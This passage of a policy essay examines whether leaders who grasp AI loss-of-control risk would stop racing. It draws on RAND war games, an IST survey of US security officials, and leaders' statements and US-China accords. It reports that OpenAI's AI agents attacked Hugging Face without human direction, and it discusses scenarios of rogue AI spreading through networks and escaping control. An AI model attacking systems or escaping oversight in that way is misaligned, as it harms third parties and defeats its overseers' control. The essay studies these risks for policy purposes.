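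The other main objection is the risk of escalation. Each cyberattack teaches the victim to protect its systems better, and once hidden sabotage no longer works, the attacker has to give up or bomb data centres on a nuclear power's territory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not rule out carefully designed deterrence, but argue that cooperation can prevent a rival's dominance without raising the chance of war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that a crash programme to build superintelligence would typically end in extreme escalation. They treat this as a reason not to start one, but it could equally be a reason to doubt that the threats would never be carried out.

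One of the models in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* supports that doubt. RAND is an American research institute that often works for the US government. In the model, the economies of the United States and China would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Deterrence fails in that equilibrium, because it succeeds only when neither side has to carry out the sabotage.

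MAIM also doesn't require leaders to understand existential risk. A president who was sure that China could control a superintelligence would have a strong reason to sabotage China's project. If the threat of sabotage kept both countries from building AGI, their leaders might be acting only out of fear of a rival, without considering loss of control.

### What players choose in simulated crises

Since few real leaders have faced this choice, some researchers put people in a simulated crisis and watch what they recommend. RAND has done this on the largest scale. Girven, who works on its exercises, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 participant-hours. Each run takes two hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that each has between ten and 16 participants, whom the organisers choose for their careers and knowledge.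 In most of the published runs, participants act as the president's senior security advisers. They receive a briefing, discuss options from their fictional staff and recommend a course of action, then repeat the process after the crisis develops.

The scenario closest to a race in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Players first learned of a Chinese programme to spend $200 billion and reach AGI within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China or speed up American development. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

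RAND's summary of the six runs doesn't give the number of players on each side. The safety-minded players wanted an understanding with China, which fits the view that leaders who take the danger seriously look for a mutual limit. But this doesn't show that learning about the danger changed anyone's mind, because players may have had these priorities before they played. Predd and colleagues also found that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

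In Robot Insurgency, a game that RAND ran four times, loss of control has already begun. Players first face a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through the world's computer networks. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought a response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far. These results weaken the hope that a warning shot would bring rivals together. Leaders may mistake an escaped AI for a Chinese attack and respond to it as one, so they would need a quick and trusted way to find out what had happened.

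European officials faced a related problem in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each of three sessions, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional government-backed AI model. In the first round, they could pressure the model's developer. In the second, they lost this leverage when a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety limits that anyone could download, so restraining one developer achieved little.

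None of these exercises compares players who know about the danger with similar players who don't. *Responding to the Unknown*, an exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology, comes closer. Its players studied research on AI risks before receiving ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, with signs of foreign interference. Running the same crisis with players who hadn't studied the research would help show what difference studying it made.

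An adviser in RAND's format can also recommend a deal with China with no player there to reject it. In another game, Intelligence Rising, players represent rival governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, so the outcome of one side's offer depends on the other's answer. Its facilitators ran it from September 2020 to July 2024 and later described its lessons in structured interviews, so those lessons depend partly on their memory.

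Players in all these games face no real consequences for their choices. They could be more reckless than a real president because racing doesn't put their own families at risk, or more cooperative because they don't have to defend an understanding with China in Congress or risk losing an election over it. Two hours is also very little time to build trust in a rival or discover that it has been cheating.

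## What surveys show about officials' grasp of the risk

Researchers who run simulated crises can see what players recommend, but they usually don't know what the players already believed about AI, which a survey can ask. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports how likely American national security specialists think an AI catastrophe is, how much risk they would accept and what they want the government to do. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), the think tank behind the *Responding to the Unknown* exercise, published the results in September 2026. Most respondents have worked in the US government, so their answers are relevant to davekasten's guess about what US officials would do if they believed in a 25% risk.

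### Who took the survey

IST invited 350 people, drawn from its own contacts and participants' suggestions, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Nearly half of those with government experience had worked in the Defense Department and a third in the White House, but only 17% in or for Congress. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped with the survey, said her institute had found this group very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

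The sample probably overstates how much officials in Washington worry about AI. About 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The survey took 30 to 50 minutes, and even with a payment of $150, people who cared about the subject were probably more willing to spend that long on it. The Future of Life Institute, which helped fund the work, published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. All the respondents were based in the United States, so their answers provide little evidence about officials in Beijing or Brussels.

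Few of those surveyed can decide whether the country pursues AGI, and most could at best advise a president. The highest-ranking people in the sample were mostly former under secretaries, former assistant secretaries and retired generals, and the 87% includes both current and former officials, although IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, described them at the launch as people who "actually have to make decisions". Their concern also contrasts with the mood in the capital. Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that in mid-September 2026 there was little agreement in Washington on whether there was much to worry about.

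### A high chance of losing control, a low chance of extinction

The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every field by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median forecast for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 respondents thought it would never follow. The respondents therefore differ from the sceptical members of Congress in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

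Their estimates of the danger depended heavily on which outcome they were considering:

| Outcome | Period | Estimates |
|---|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | Median of 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people | Before 2050 | 26% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 40% gave at least 5% |
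| AI causes human extinction | Within 50 years | A majority gave less than a 1% chance |

The 40% comes from a press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). It describes the control question as being about AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is close to the meaning of loss of control used here. The press release also mistakenly says that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. The median respondent gave it a 33% chance, and 87% gave it at least 10%.

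Someone who sees a 33% chance of losing control within ten years and just under a 1% chance of extinction within 50 years must think that at most about 3% of such losses of control would lead to extinction in that time. By the same reasoning, if they see less than a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people before 2050, they must think that at most about 15% of such losses would lead to one. IST hasn't published how many respondents gave each pair of answers, but the median estimate for loss of control was 33% and a majority put extinction below 1%, so many of them must hold something like this view.

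Respondents may have had considered reasons for separating loss of control from catastrophe, since the 2024 interim report on AI safety also separates them. Several respondents described loss of control as a slow erosion of human oversight, in which people forget what they have handed over to AI and lose the skills to take it back. When asked for the top three AI threats to national security, 39% of respondents included humans gradually ceding agency to AI, compared with 72% who included deliberate misuse by adversaries.

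But a precise probability doesn't show that the respondent who gave it can state the argument for loss of control. Nobody asked respondents to explain how an AI would escape or what would happen next, and some may never have worked out what a very capable AI would do once nobody could stop it. A few argued in writing that people could still manage a system with no will of its own, which resembles the error, noted by Rendall and colleagues, of thinking that AI must be conscious to be dangerous.

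In the earlier two-power example, a leader who put the risk of catastrophe at 33% would want to match the rival, while one who put it below 5% would race whatever the rival did. The same respondent could therefore seem open to an agreement or committed to racing, depending on whether they based their advice on their estimate for loss of control or for mass death.

They also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. A president who plans to race until the danger becomes obvious would get conflicting advice from this group about whether to expect such a warning.

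### How much risk they would accept

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of AI leadership. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%. Another 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who would accept at least 20%. About a quarter said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

The survey's best-known result compares these limits with the respondents' own estimates of the risk. According to IST, 61% put the chance of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. The comparison covers only the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions. Of these, 25 (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, nine (16%) in the same range, and 22 (39%) in a lower range. The 61% is therefore 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey.

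Some of the nine who chose the same range for both the risk and the most they would accept may have thought the risk was below their limit. Someone who thought the risk was 2% and would accept 4% would have chosen "one percent to under five percent" both times. Only 25 of the 56, fewer than half, clearly thought the risk was too high. *AI and the Future of National Security* nevertheless states in one chart heading that "most experts" place the risk above their own threshold.

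Even those 25 did not say they would stop. They were asked how much risk society should accept, and the question did not mention what rivals were doing. An adviser who reasons like the states in Tan's model could believe society should accept at most a 1% risk, estimate the actual risk at 10%, and still recommend racing.

The question also mentioned only economic and strategic benefits. When respondents wrote about what AI could do for humanity, more than half named health, including cures for most diseases and relief from the effects of ageing. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk is much higher if AI lengthens lives, so some respondents might have set higher limits if the question had mentioned medicine.

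### Speed, safety and arms control

On the balance between developing AI quickly and developing it safely, respondents were almost evenly divided:

| Preferred balance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritise speed | 2% |
| Lean toward speed | 27% |
| Balanced | 38% |
| Lean toward safety | 20% |
| Strongly prioritise safety | 12% |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as a slight skew toward caution, because 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed, a gap of three or four people. The gap was wider at the extremes, where about 13 people strongly favoured safety and only about two strongly favoured speed. The "balanced" group may also want more caution than the government now shows. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 ranked the risks of moving too slowly above those of imperfect alignment, so even weighting them equally would be a change.

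Respondents' written comments show the same split over whether to race or restrain. Some wanted the United States to concentrate on winning the competition, while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if that made American AI less capable. IST does not report how many held each view. One respondent complained that leaders had focused too much on risk and were holding back innovation, while another thought AI was becoming dangerous sooner than expected.

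The question closest to AGI was which kind of AI developers should prioritise. Only 10% chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous. General-purpose systems with little autonomy and narrow systems with a lot of autonomy got 28% each, and narrow systems with little autonomy got 22%. Few respondents, then, want developers to prioritise AGI. But a general who would rather have better missile-detection software might still oppose a ban on AGI, especially if China were building it.

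Support for agreed limits was stronger. Sixty-one percent of respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, 10% did not, and 17% were unsure. Most of the 14 people who wrote their own answer supported agreements with conditions. Some doubted that anyone could enforce them, and others wanted non-binding rules first. But only 44% thought international coordination was an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, the lowest figure for any measure. About three-quarters thought testing AI models was effective. These answers fit the view that informed people would accept limits if they could trust rivals to keep to them. However, the arms control question was about weapons, and a country could keep such an agreement while building AGI in a civilian laboratory.

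Nearly everyone supported some limits on military use of AI. About 96% said that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said that AI should not control nuclear command systems on its own. A smaller majority, 56%, wanted a ban on AI that kills without human authorisation. None of these limits would slow an AI company, and a person could support all of them without having heard the argument that AGI might escape control.

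### What they think of their superiors

Respondents were harshly critical of senior officials' understanding of AI. Several said these officials lack technical expertise, which leaves the government dependent on companies to explain what AI can do. In their view, policymakers struggle to tell sales talk from technical fact. One respondent wrote that the national security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI", meaning that it hasn't grasped how fast AI is improving. Others thought leaders expected too much of today's systems and underestimated how hard they are to fit into military equipment.

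These comments answered a question about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, so respondents were prompted to describe one. Still, they come from people who have worked in these institutions, and they fit the account of Washington in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Officials who can't check a company's claims have to decide whether to trust it, and they may dismiss its warnings of danger as marketing or believe its promises of safety.

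### Interviews from before ChatGPT

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people at length in late 2019 and 2020. Some were civil servants in the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Others worked for companies or campaign groups. All dealt with AI or biotechnology, though not all worked on catastrophic risks. Nathan and Hyams say the group was too small to support general claims, but the interviews show how officials reasoned.

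Most doubted that governments could handle a catastrophe from new technology, and several expected serious action only after a disaster. One person who had written AI policy, when pressed, wasn't sure what the response would be if AI quickly developed powerful and harmful abilities. Six years later, respondents to the IST survey similarly complained that the government still had no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign of lost control.

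The interviews also suggest why some leaders may never learn the argument. One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophe "scares" senior leaders and that officials who manage risk would find it too far-fetched. This interviewee suggested the phrase "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time for anything beyond the next task. An adviser who softens the language to get a hearing may get money for research without the leader realizing that the subject is human extinction.

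One interviewee described a senior aide to a member of Congress who became convinced that the government should take some risks from AI more seriously. The aide helped change a few words in a directive so that a significant sum went to research on ethics, although the member, according to the interviewee, didn't really care about the issues or understand them. Surveys of advisers may therefore matter more than the advisers' rank suggests, at least for small decisions, though it is much harder to imagine an aide getting a halt to AGI adopted without the president noticing.

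Nathan and Hyams compare these risks to climate change, where many senior policymakers accept the science but still don't act decisively. They cite climate policy research finding that even well-meaning leaders struggle to make large changes without losing their jobs. If the same is true of AI, a leader could understand the danger, not want to race, and still do very little.

### Knowing of a risk and imagining it

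In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts that many decision-makers now know AI might pose an existential risk. But he asks how vividly they imagine it and whether they are willing to take unconventional steps to prevent it. He worries that the world could sleepwalk, or even race, into a catastrophe that many people knew was possible. He bases this impression on a year of debates and meetings rather than a study.

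This distinction applies to the IST survey, where a respondent can type "33%" in a few seconds, much as they would estimate the chance of a recession, without thinking about what would happen to their own children. Some of the officials whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed also moved quickly from possible threats to practical tasks. One British official talked about threats from future technology in the early days of Covid-19, then turned to how a small team with little red tape and a direct link to central government could respond. Turning quickly to practical tasks is useful in most jobs, but it tends to produce conventional steps.

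The IST survey is good evidence that respondents have reached two of the four grades of understanding, hearing the claim and giving it a probability. A few respondents also stated part of the argument in their written answers. The survey provides hardly any evidence that respondents' probabilities affect their decisions. The closest evidence is the comparison between their probabilities and their own limits, but many respondents had probably never set a limit before IST asked for one.

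### Whether belief goes with support for limits

IST hasn't published a comparison of respondents' risk estimates with their policy preferences, but the published totals allow a partial one. In those totals, 87% gave at least a 10% chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, while only 32% favoured safety over speed. Assuming nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 55% of respondents saw that much risk but didn't favour safety, since the 32% who did could all be among the 87%. At least half of respondents put the chance at 33% or more, so by the same calculation at least 18% gave an estimate that high without favouring safety.

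This counts against the simplest version of the view that people who understood the risk would stop, at least if "understanding" means giving loss of control a substantial probability. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that most of these people put extinction below 1%, so they haven't accepted the main claim. The estimates for catastrophe don't count against the view, because only 26% of respondents put that risk at 10% or higher, and all or none of them could be among the 32% who favoured safety.

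People with higher estimates may still favour safety more often than people with lower ones. IST has the survey answers needed to check this and has invited other researchers to analyse them. Even a clear link would not show that higher estimates lead people to favour safety, since someone who already distrusts the technology industry may both give a high estimate and favour caution.

A second survey of the same 111 people would be more informative. The first closed just before news broke that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without any person directing them to. Tkeshelashvili said in IST's press release that such incidents would have influenced the results. A second survey could show whose estimates had risen and whether those people had moved toward safety, an agreement with China or a faster American programme.

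## What political leaders have said about the risk and what they have done

By September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, heads of government and legislators were arguing publicly about whether AI could escape human control. Unlike most of IST's respondents, they can start or stop a national programme. But a president speaks to voters, investors and rivals at once, so governments' actions in those months are better evidence of their leaders' beliefs than speeches are.

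### Trump

On 14 September 2026, President Trump pushed back against calls for AI safety rules for the third time in three days, according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026). The head of Anthropic had just called on the industry to slow down. In other posts that week, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington*, Trump wrote that whoever wins AI wins, and that only China was happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told him that AI "will not be taking over" and "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

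Some officials in Trump's government had already become more cautious. The Los Angeles Times reports that new models had alarmed them, and that over the summer they reversed course and backed a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced systems. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on safety. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Smartmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“* notes that it sets no consequences for a company that breaks it.

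Trump has acted more forcefully against binding rules. Lautier recalls in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge AI laws passed by states such as California. In the same order, he told his AI adviser, David Sacks, to prepare a single federal law to replace them. The summer framework is also narrow, because it applies when a company releases a model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, so rules about release might not have prevented the attack.

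Trump said the most about the danger in a 60 Minutes interview, which CBS News published on 8 November as *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). The interviewer, Ross Douthat, reminded him that some heads of AI companies see a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity. Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway. When Douthat asked whether he simply thought the risk wasn't real, Trump said it was "not nearly as real" as people claim, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). He added that the Justice Department could manage the risk. As proof, he said officials had told the head of a large AI company to "get ready to go to jail", and that the man then changed everything. Trump wouldn't name him, and Smartmania found no public confirmation of the story.

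Trump sounded more open to rules in the same interview. Lautier reports that he said "absolutely" when Douthat asked if he would work with Democrats on AI safety. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He didn't name a rule he would accept.

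On 19 November he told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. As quoted by The Daily Jagran (2026), he then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" it. Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* quotes him as saying "robust" instead of "globalist". If he said "globalist", he could still accept an American law, but "robust" would rule out most domestic rules too.

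On this record, Trump is at the first of the four grades of understanding. He has heard that AI might kill everyone and thinks people exaggerate the risk, but he has given no probability. Nothing he said shows that he can state the argument for loss of control, and his confidence in the Justice Department suggests that he may not know it. The threat of prosecution can make an executive more careful, but it can't deter an AI that has already escaped or help an honest engineer who doesn't know what goals a system has acquired. Trump could know the argument and find it weak, but he has not said where he thinks it fails.

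### Vance, Bessent and former officials

Vice President Vance has given a clearer reason for not stopping. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Three months later he told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an American race with China can end in human extinction. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could then end up under the power of Chinese AI.

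Vance has read *AI 2027*, so he has at least seen the argument that humans could lose control of AI, and he may have reached the second grade of understanding. His answer also doesn't rule out a pause that China joined. It fits the view that informed leaders race because their rivals will, although he spoke more than a year before the Hugging Face attack and gave no probability.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the talks with China while insisting that the competition continues. Before leaving for Shenzhen in November, he said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him on keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also talked about serious incidents and misunderstandings between the two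 governments. A minister worried only about a faulty military system or a large cyberattack would use the same words, so they are weak evidence that he has considered extinction.

Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI under President Biden, thinks the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. His advice closely resembles Aschenbrenner's. While he was in the White House, the administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, the main tool for building such a lead. It did not reach the point of using the lead for safety, so nobody knows whether it would have.

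### Xi and the Party's reasons to fear AI

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has mentioned loss of control more often than Trump has, though only in general terms. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Los Angeles Times that Xi named technological loss of control as a risk in a prominent speech in July 2026, and that it was appearing more often in official documents. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that China and the United States were able and obliged to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Earlier that day, Trump had posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is".

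Some of Xi's other policies are hard to reconcile with this. According to The Daily Jagran, he urged countries to adopt open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July, and has since proposed an open-source community for the BRICS countries, a group that includes India and Russia. Anyone can download and modify an open-source model, and nobody can recall it afterwards. If Xi expected models to become capable of escaping control, he would have reason to stop companies from giving away their best ones. He may think today's models are far from that point, or he may value the influence that free models bring more than the safety of keeping them private.

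A week before the summit, China's spy chief published an article warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An unnamed US official told the Los Angeles Times that this assessment matched private thinking inside Xi's government. That would be important if true, because leaders have less reason to exaggerate in private. But the official may have been relying on intelligence that outsiders can't check, or may have wanted to help one side of Trump's team, which was divided over whether to negotiate.

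The article also gives a reason for caution that does not depend on extinction. A ruling party that cares most about staying in power should fear any system it can't control, even one that would never kill anybody. Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome that fear. But such a party may be satisfied with tighter control over companies and the public, and may even want a very powerful AI that obeys it. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees the problem as one for international negotiation.

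The record therefore shows that Xi has reached the first grade, and people around him may have gone further. Neither he nor the spy chief has publicly given a probability.

China's position in the race also means it gives up less by calling for restraint. In the earlier two-power example, suppose A has an 80% chance of winning a race instead of an even chance, and both leaders put d at 5%. If both race, A can expect 88 × 0.9 = 79.2 and B can expect 52 × 0.9 = 46.8. If both hold back, each gets 78.4. A slightly prefers the race, while B would gain 31.6 from a mutual halt. So the leader of the weaker power might call for limits and the leader of the stronger one reject them, even though they agree completely about the danger. Chan similarly said that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind.

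### Whether China is racing to AGI

Trump says Xi is "all-in" on the technology. China says publicly that it cares more about using AI throughout its economy than about frontier research, and its diplomats blame the United States for the most dangerous advances. If China is describing its priorities accurately, American leaders who race for fear of a Chinese AGI are mistaken about their rival, as Rotblat was when he worked on the atomic bomb for fear of a German one.

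The best evidence for China's position is how little computing power it has. The United States has roughly 16 times as much, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. These figures suggest that China is not making an all-out national effort to build AGI first. But American export controls keep many of the best chips out of China, so the shortage doesn't show how much computing power Beijing would buy if it could.

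But according to 80,000 Hours, Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. American officials have found evidence that groups linked to China are trying to steal or copy the most advanced American models. A country could do all this to get good, cheap AI for its factories, without trying to reach AGI first. The same models and skills would still shorten a later race if Xi decided to start one. American planners therefore have some reason to worry about China even if it isn't racing now, though less reason to treat every month as decisive.

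Trump told 60 Minutes that China was a year behind in AI, and Sacks has said six to nine months. Both estimates leave the United States some room to slow down without losing its lead, but Sacks concluded that "every month counts".

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in spring 2026 to begin talks on AI safety, but the talks had not begun by mid-September. Scott Kennedy, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought a meeting before the Washington summit "entirely unlikely". But China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that the two sides had discussed AI before the summit, during trade consultations, and called the exchanges candid and constructive.

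After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel, but found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole.

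In November Bessent said the countries would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and would continue the dialogue in Shenzhen. After Trump and Xi met there, he told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, as the American broadcaster VOA points out, so each side can later describe it differently.

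In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later told PBS that the agreement was "relatively low-hanging fruit" but showed that such agreements were possible. He wanted further steps near the top of the agenda for 2026.

| Measure | What it asks for | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
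| US framework, summer 2026 | A loose process for releasing the most advanced models | Training a model, and using it inside the company |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Leaving or breaking the accord, at no set cost |
| US-China incident channel, September | Prompt warning of serious incidents | The work that led to the incident |
| US-China dialogue, September and November | Sharing of risks, benefits and testing methods | Building and releasing a model that fails a test |
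| US-China military understanding, November | A human part in military decisions made with AI | All civilian AI, and how much the human actually decides |

None of these measures limits how capable an AI system may be or how much computing power a company may use to train it. A government could comply with all of them and still build superintelligence as fast as possible.

The channel could still help in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency game, where a prompt and honest message from Beijing might prevent a war. But a government that has just lost control of its own AI might not want to admit it to a rival, and the rival might not believe the message.

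The military understanding may be hard to keep under pressure. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders in wartime could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. A person who approves hundreds of recommendations an hour is not really making the decisions. The understanding could prevent a terrible mistake with a weapon, but it would do little about a system that escapes from a company's data centre.

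Sarah Kreps, of Cornell University, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI important to global competition. She thought this made aggressive joint action very difficult. The US would also have to verify compliance with a stronger deal, and top US officials doubted that they could.

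### Legislators who want a ban

Some members of Congress go much further than either president. Senator Sanders has proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with advice from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. VOA reports that in late November Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it couldn't wait until 2027 to do so. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

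*Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects statements by American politicians of both parties. One of them said in summer 2025 that the race to be first in AI might be "the race to be the first to lose control". Another asked whether, if any country lost control, the result could be an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. These two can evidently state part of the argument. A third, objecting to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. That vote has a real effect, but the politician also objected on states' rights grounds and might have voted the same way without any fear of AI.

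In Britain, ControlAI has come close to testing whether briefings change legislators' positions. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, reports that it briefed more than 200 parliamentarians between December 2024 and January 2026, and that about half of the British lawmakers it briefed went on to support its campaign. More than 110 of them now recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. ControlAI began by writing to every lawmaker without an introduction, and it says it often met lawmakers who had never heard of the risk but who left the meeting as supporters. If that is right, it supports the view that politicians hold back mostly from ignorance.

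But lawmakers chose whether to accept the meeting. Britain's two Houses of Parliament have roughly 1,400 members, so 110 supporters would be about 8% of them. If 8% of members were already inclined to sign and were the keenest to meet, ControlAI could have got the same figures without changing anyone's mind. It could learn more by asking lawmakers their views before each meeting as well as afterwards. It could also brief a random half of the lawmakers who agree to meet, then compare the two halves before briefing the rest.

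Backbenchers also risk very little by supporting the campaign. Members of the House of Lords don't face voters, and none of these lawmakers would be held responsible for what China does if Britain stops. One supporter went further and proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, describing superintelligent AI as systems that could "escape human oversight". The campaign has also led to two debates in the House of Lords. A minister backing the campaign against the Treasury would be stronger evidence that leaders who understand the risk would limit AGI.

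### Britain after Bletchley

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, described the danger unusually clearly. He said that in unlikely but extreme cases humanity could completely lose control of AI through superintelligence. In the same speech he said Britain would not rush to regulate, because it couldn't write sensible laws for something it didn't yet understand. A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both joined the summit's declaration, which recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

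Sunak then acted on his concern by founding and funding a government institute to test advanced models, but he set no limits on developers. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 but has not introduced the promised law. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

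Fear of losing a race to China is unlikely to explain why Britain has waited, since it has no national programme to build AGI. Ministers might think a British law would achieve little while the main companies are American, or they might want those companies' investment. They could also sincerely accept Sunak's argument for waiting. His argument is an example of the "evidence dilemma", and three years later ministers still hadn't said what evidence would be enough to stop waiting.

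### Rival explanations of the gap

Some leaders mention the danger but do little about it, perhaps because they don't believe it is real, fear a rival, want the money, or have a different danger in mind.

Disbelief in the risk fits Trump's own words better than any other explanation. He has called the fear of AI a hoax, and when Douthat gave him the chance to say the danger was real but worth accepting, he said it was exaggerated. A president could say this only to calm markets, but disbelief also fits what he has done, including an accord without penalties. It fits his officials less well, because new models alarmed some of them enough to change policy. People in the US government believe in the risk to different degrees, and policy may depend on who takes part in each decision.

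If fear of China were the main reason Trump opposes limits, he should want limits that bind China as well. He agreed to a dialogue, but in Shenzhen he rejected anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. His officials' doubts about enforcement are a reason to demand strong inspections or look for easier ways to check compliance, but they don't explain opposing limits in general. A government that fears falling behind should also avoid helping its rival. The United States still restricts China's access to advanced chips, but it has allowed some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors, and 80,000 Hours argues that China couldn't keep up without American help. Selling those chips makes more sense if the government also cares about exports.

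Economic interest could explain the chip sales and Trump's enthusiasm for data centres, which in his 60 Minutes interview he linked to not losing "a cash cow" to other countries. Investors also care about regulation. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq share index fell by 5.5%, its largest daily fall since April 2025, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, which links the fall to worries that a Democratic Congress would tighten AI rules. Markets fall for many reasons at once, but a president who watches share prices would notice. An economic motive alone can't justify a high risk of extinction, because extinction would also destroy the economic gains. The motive probably makes leaders more willing to believe that the danger is small.

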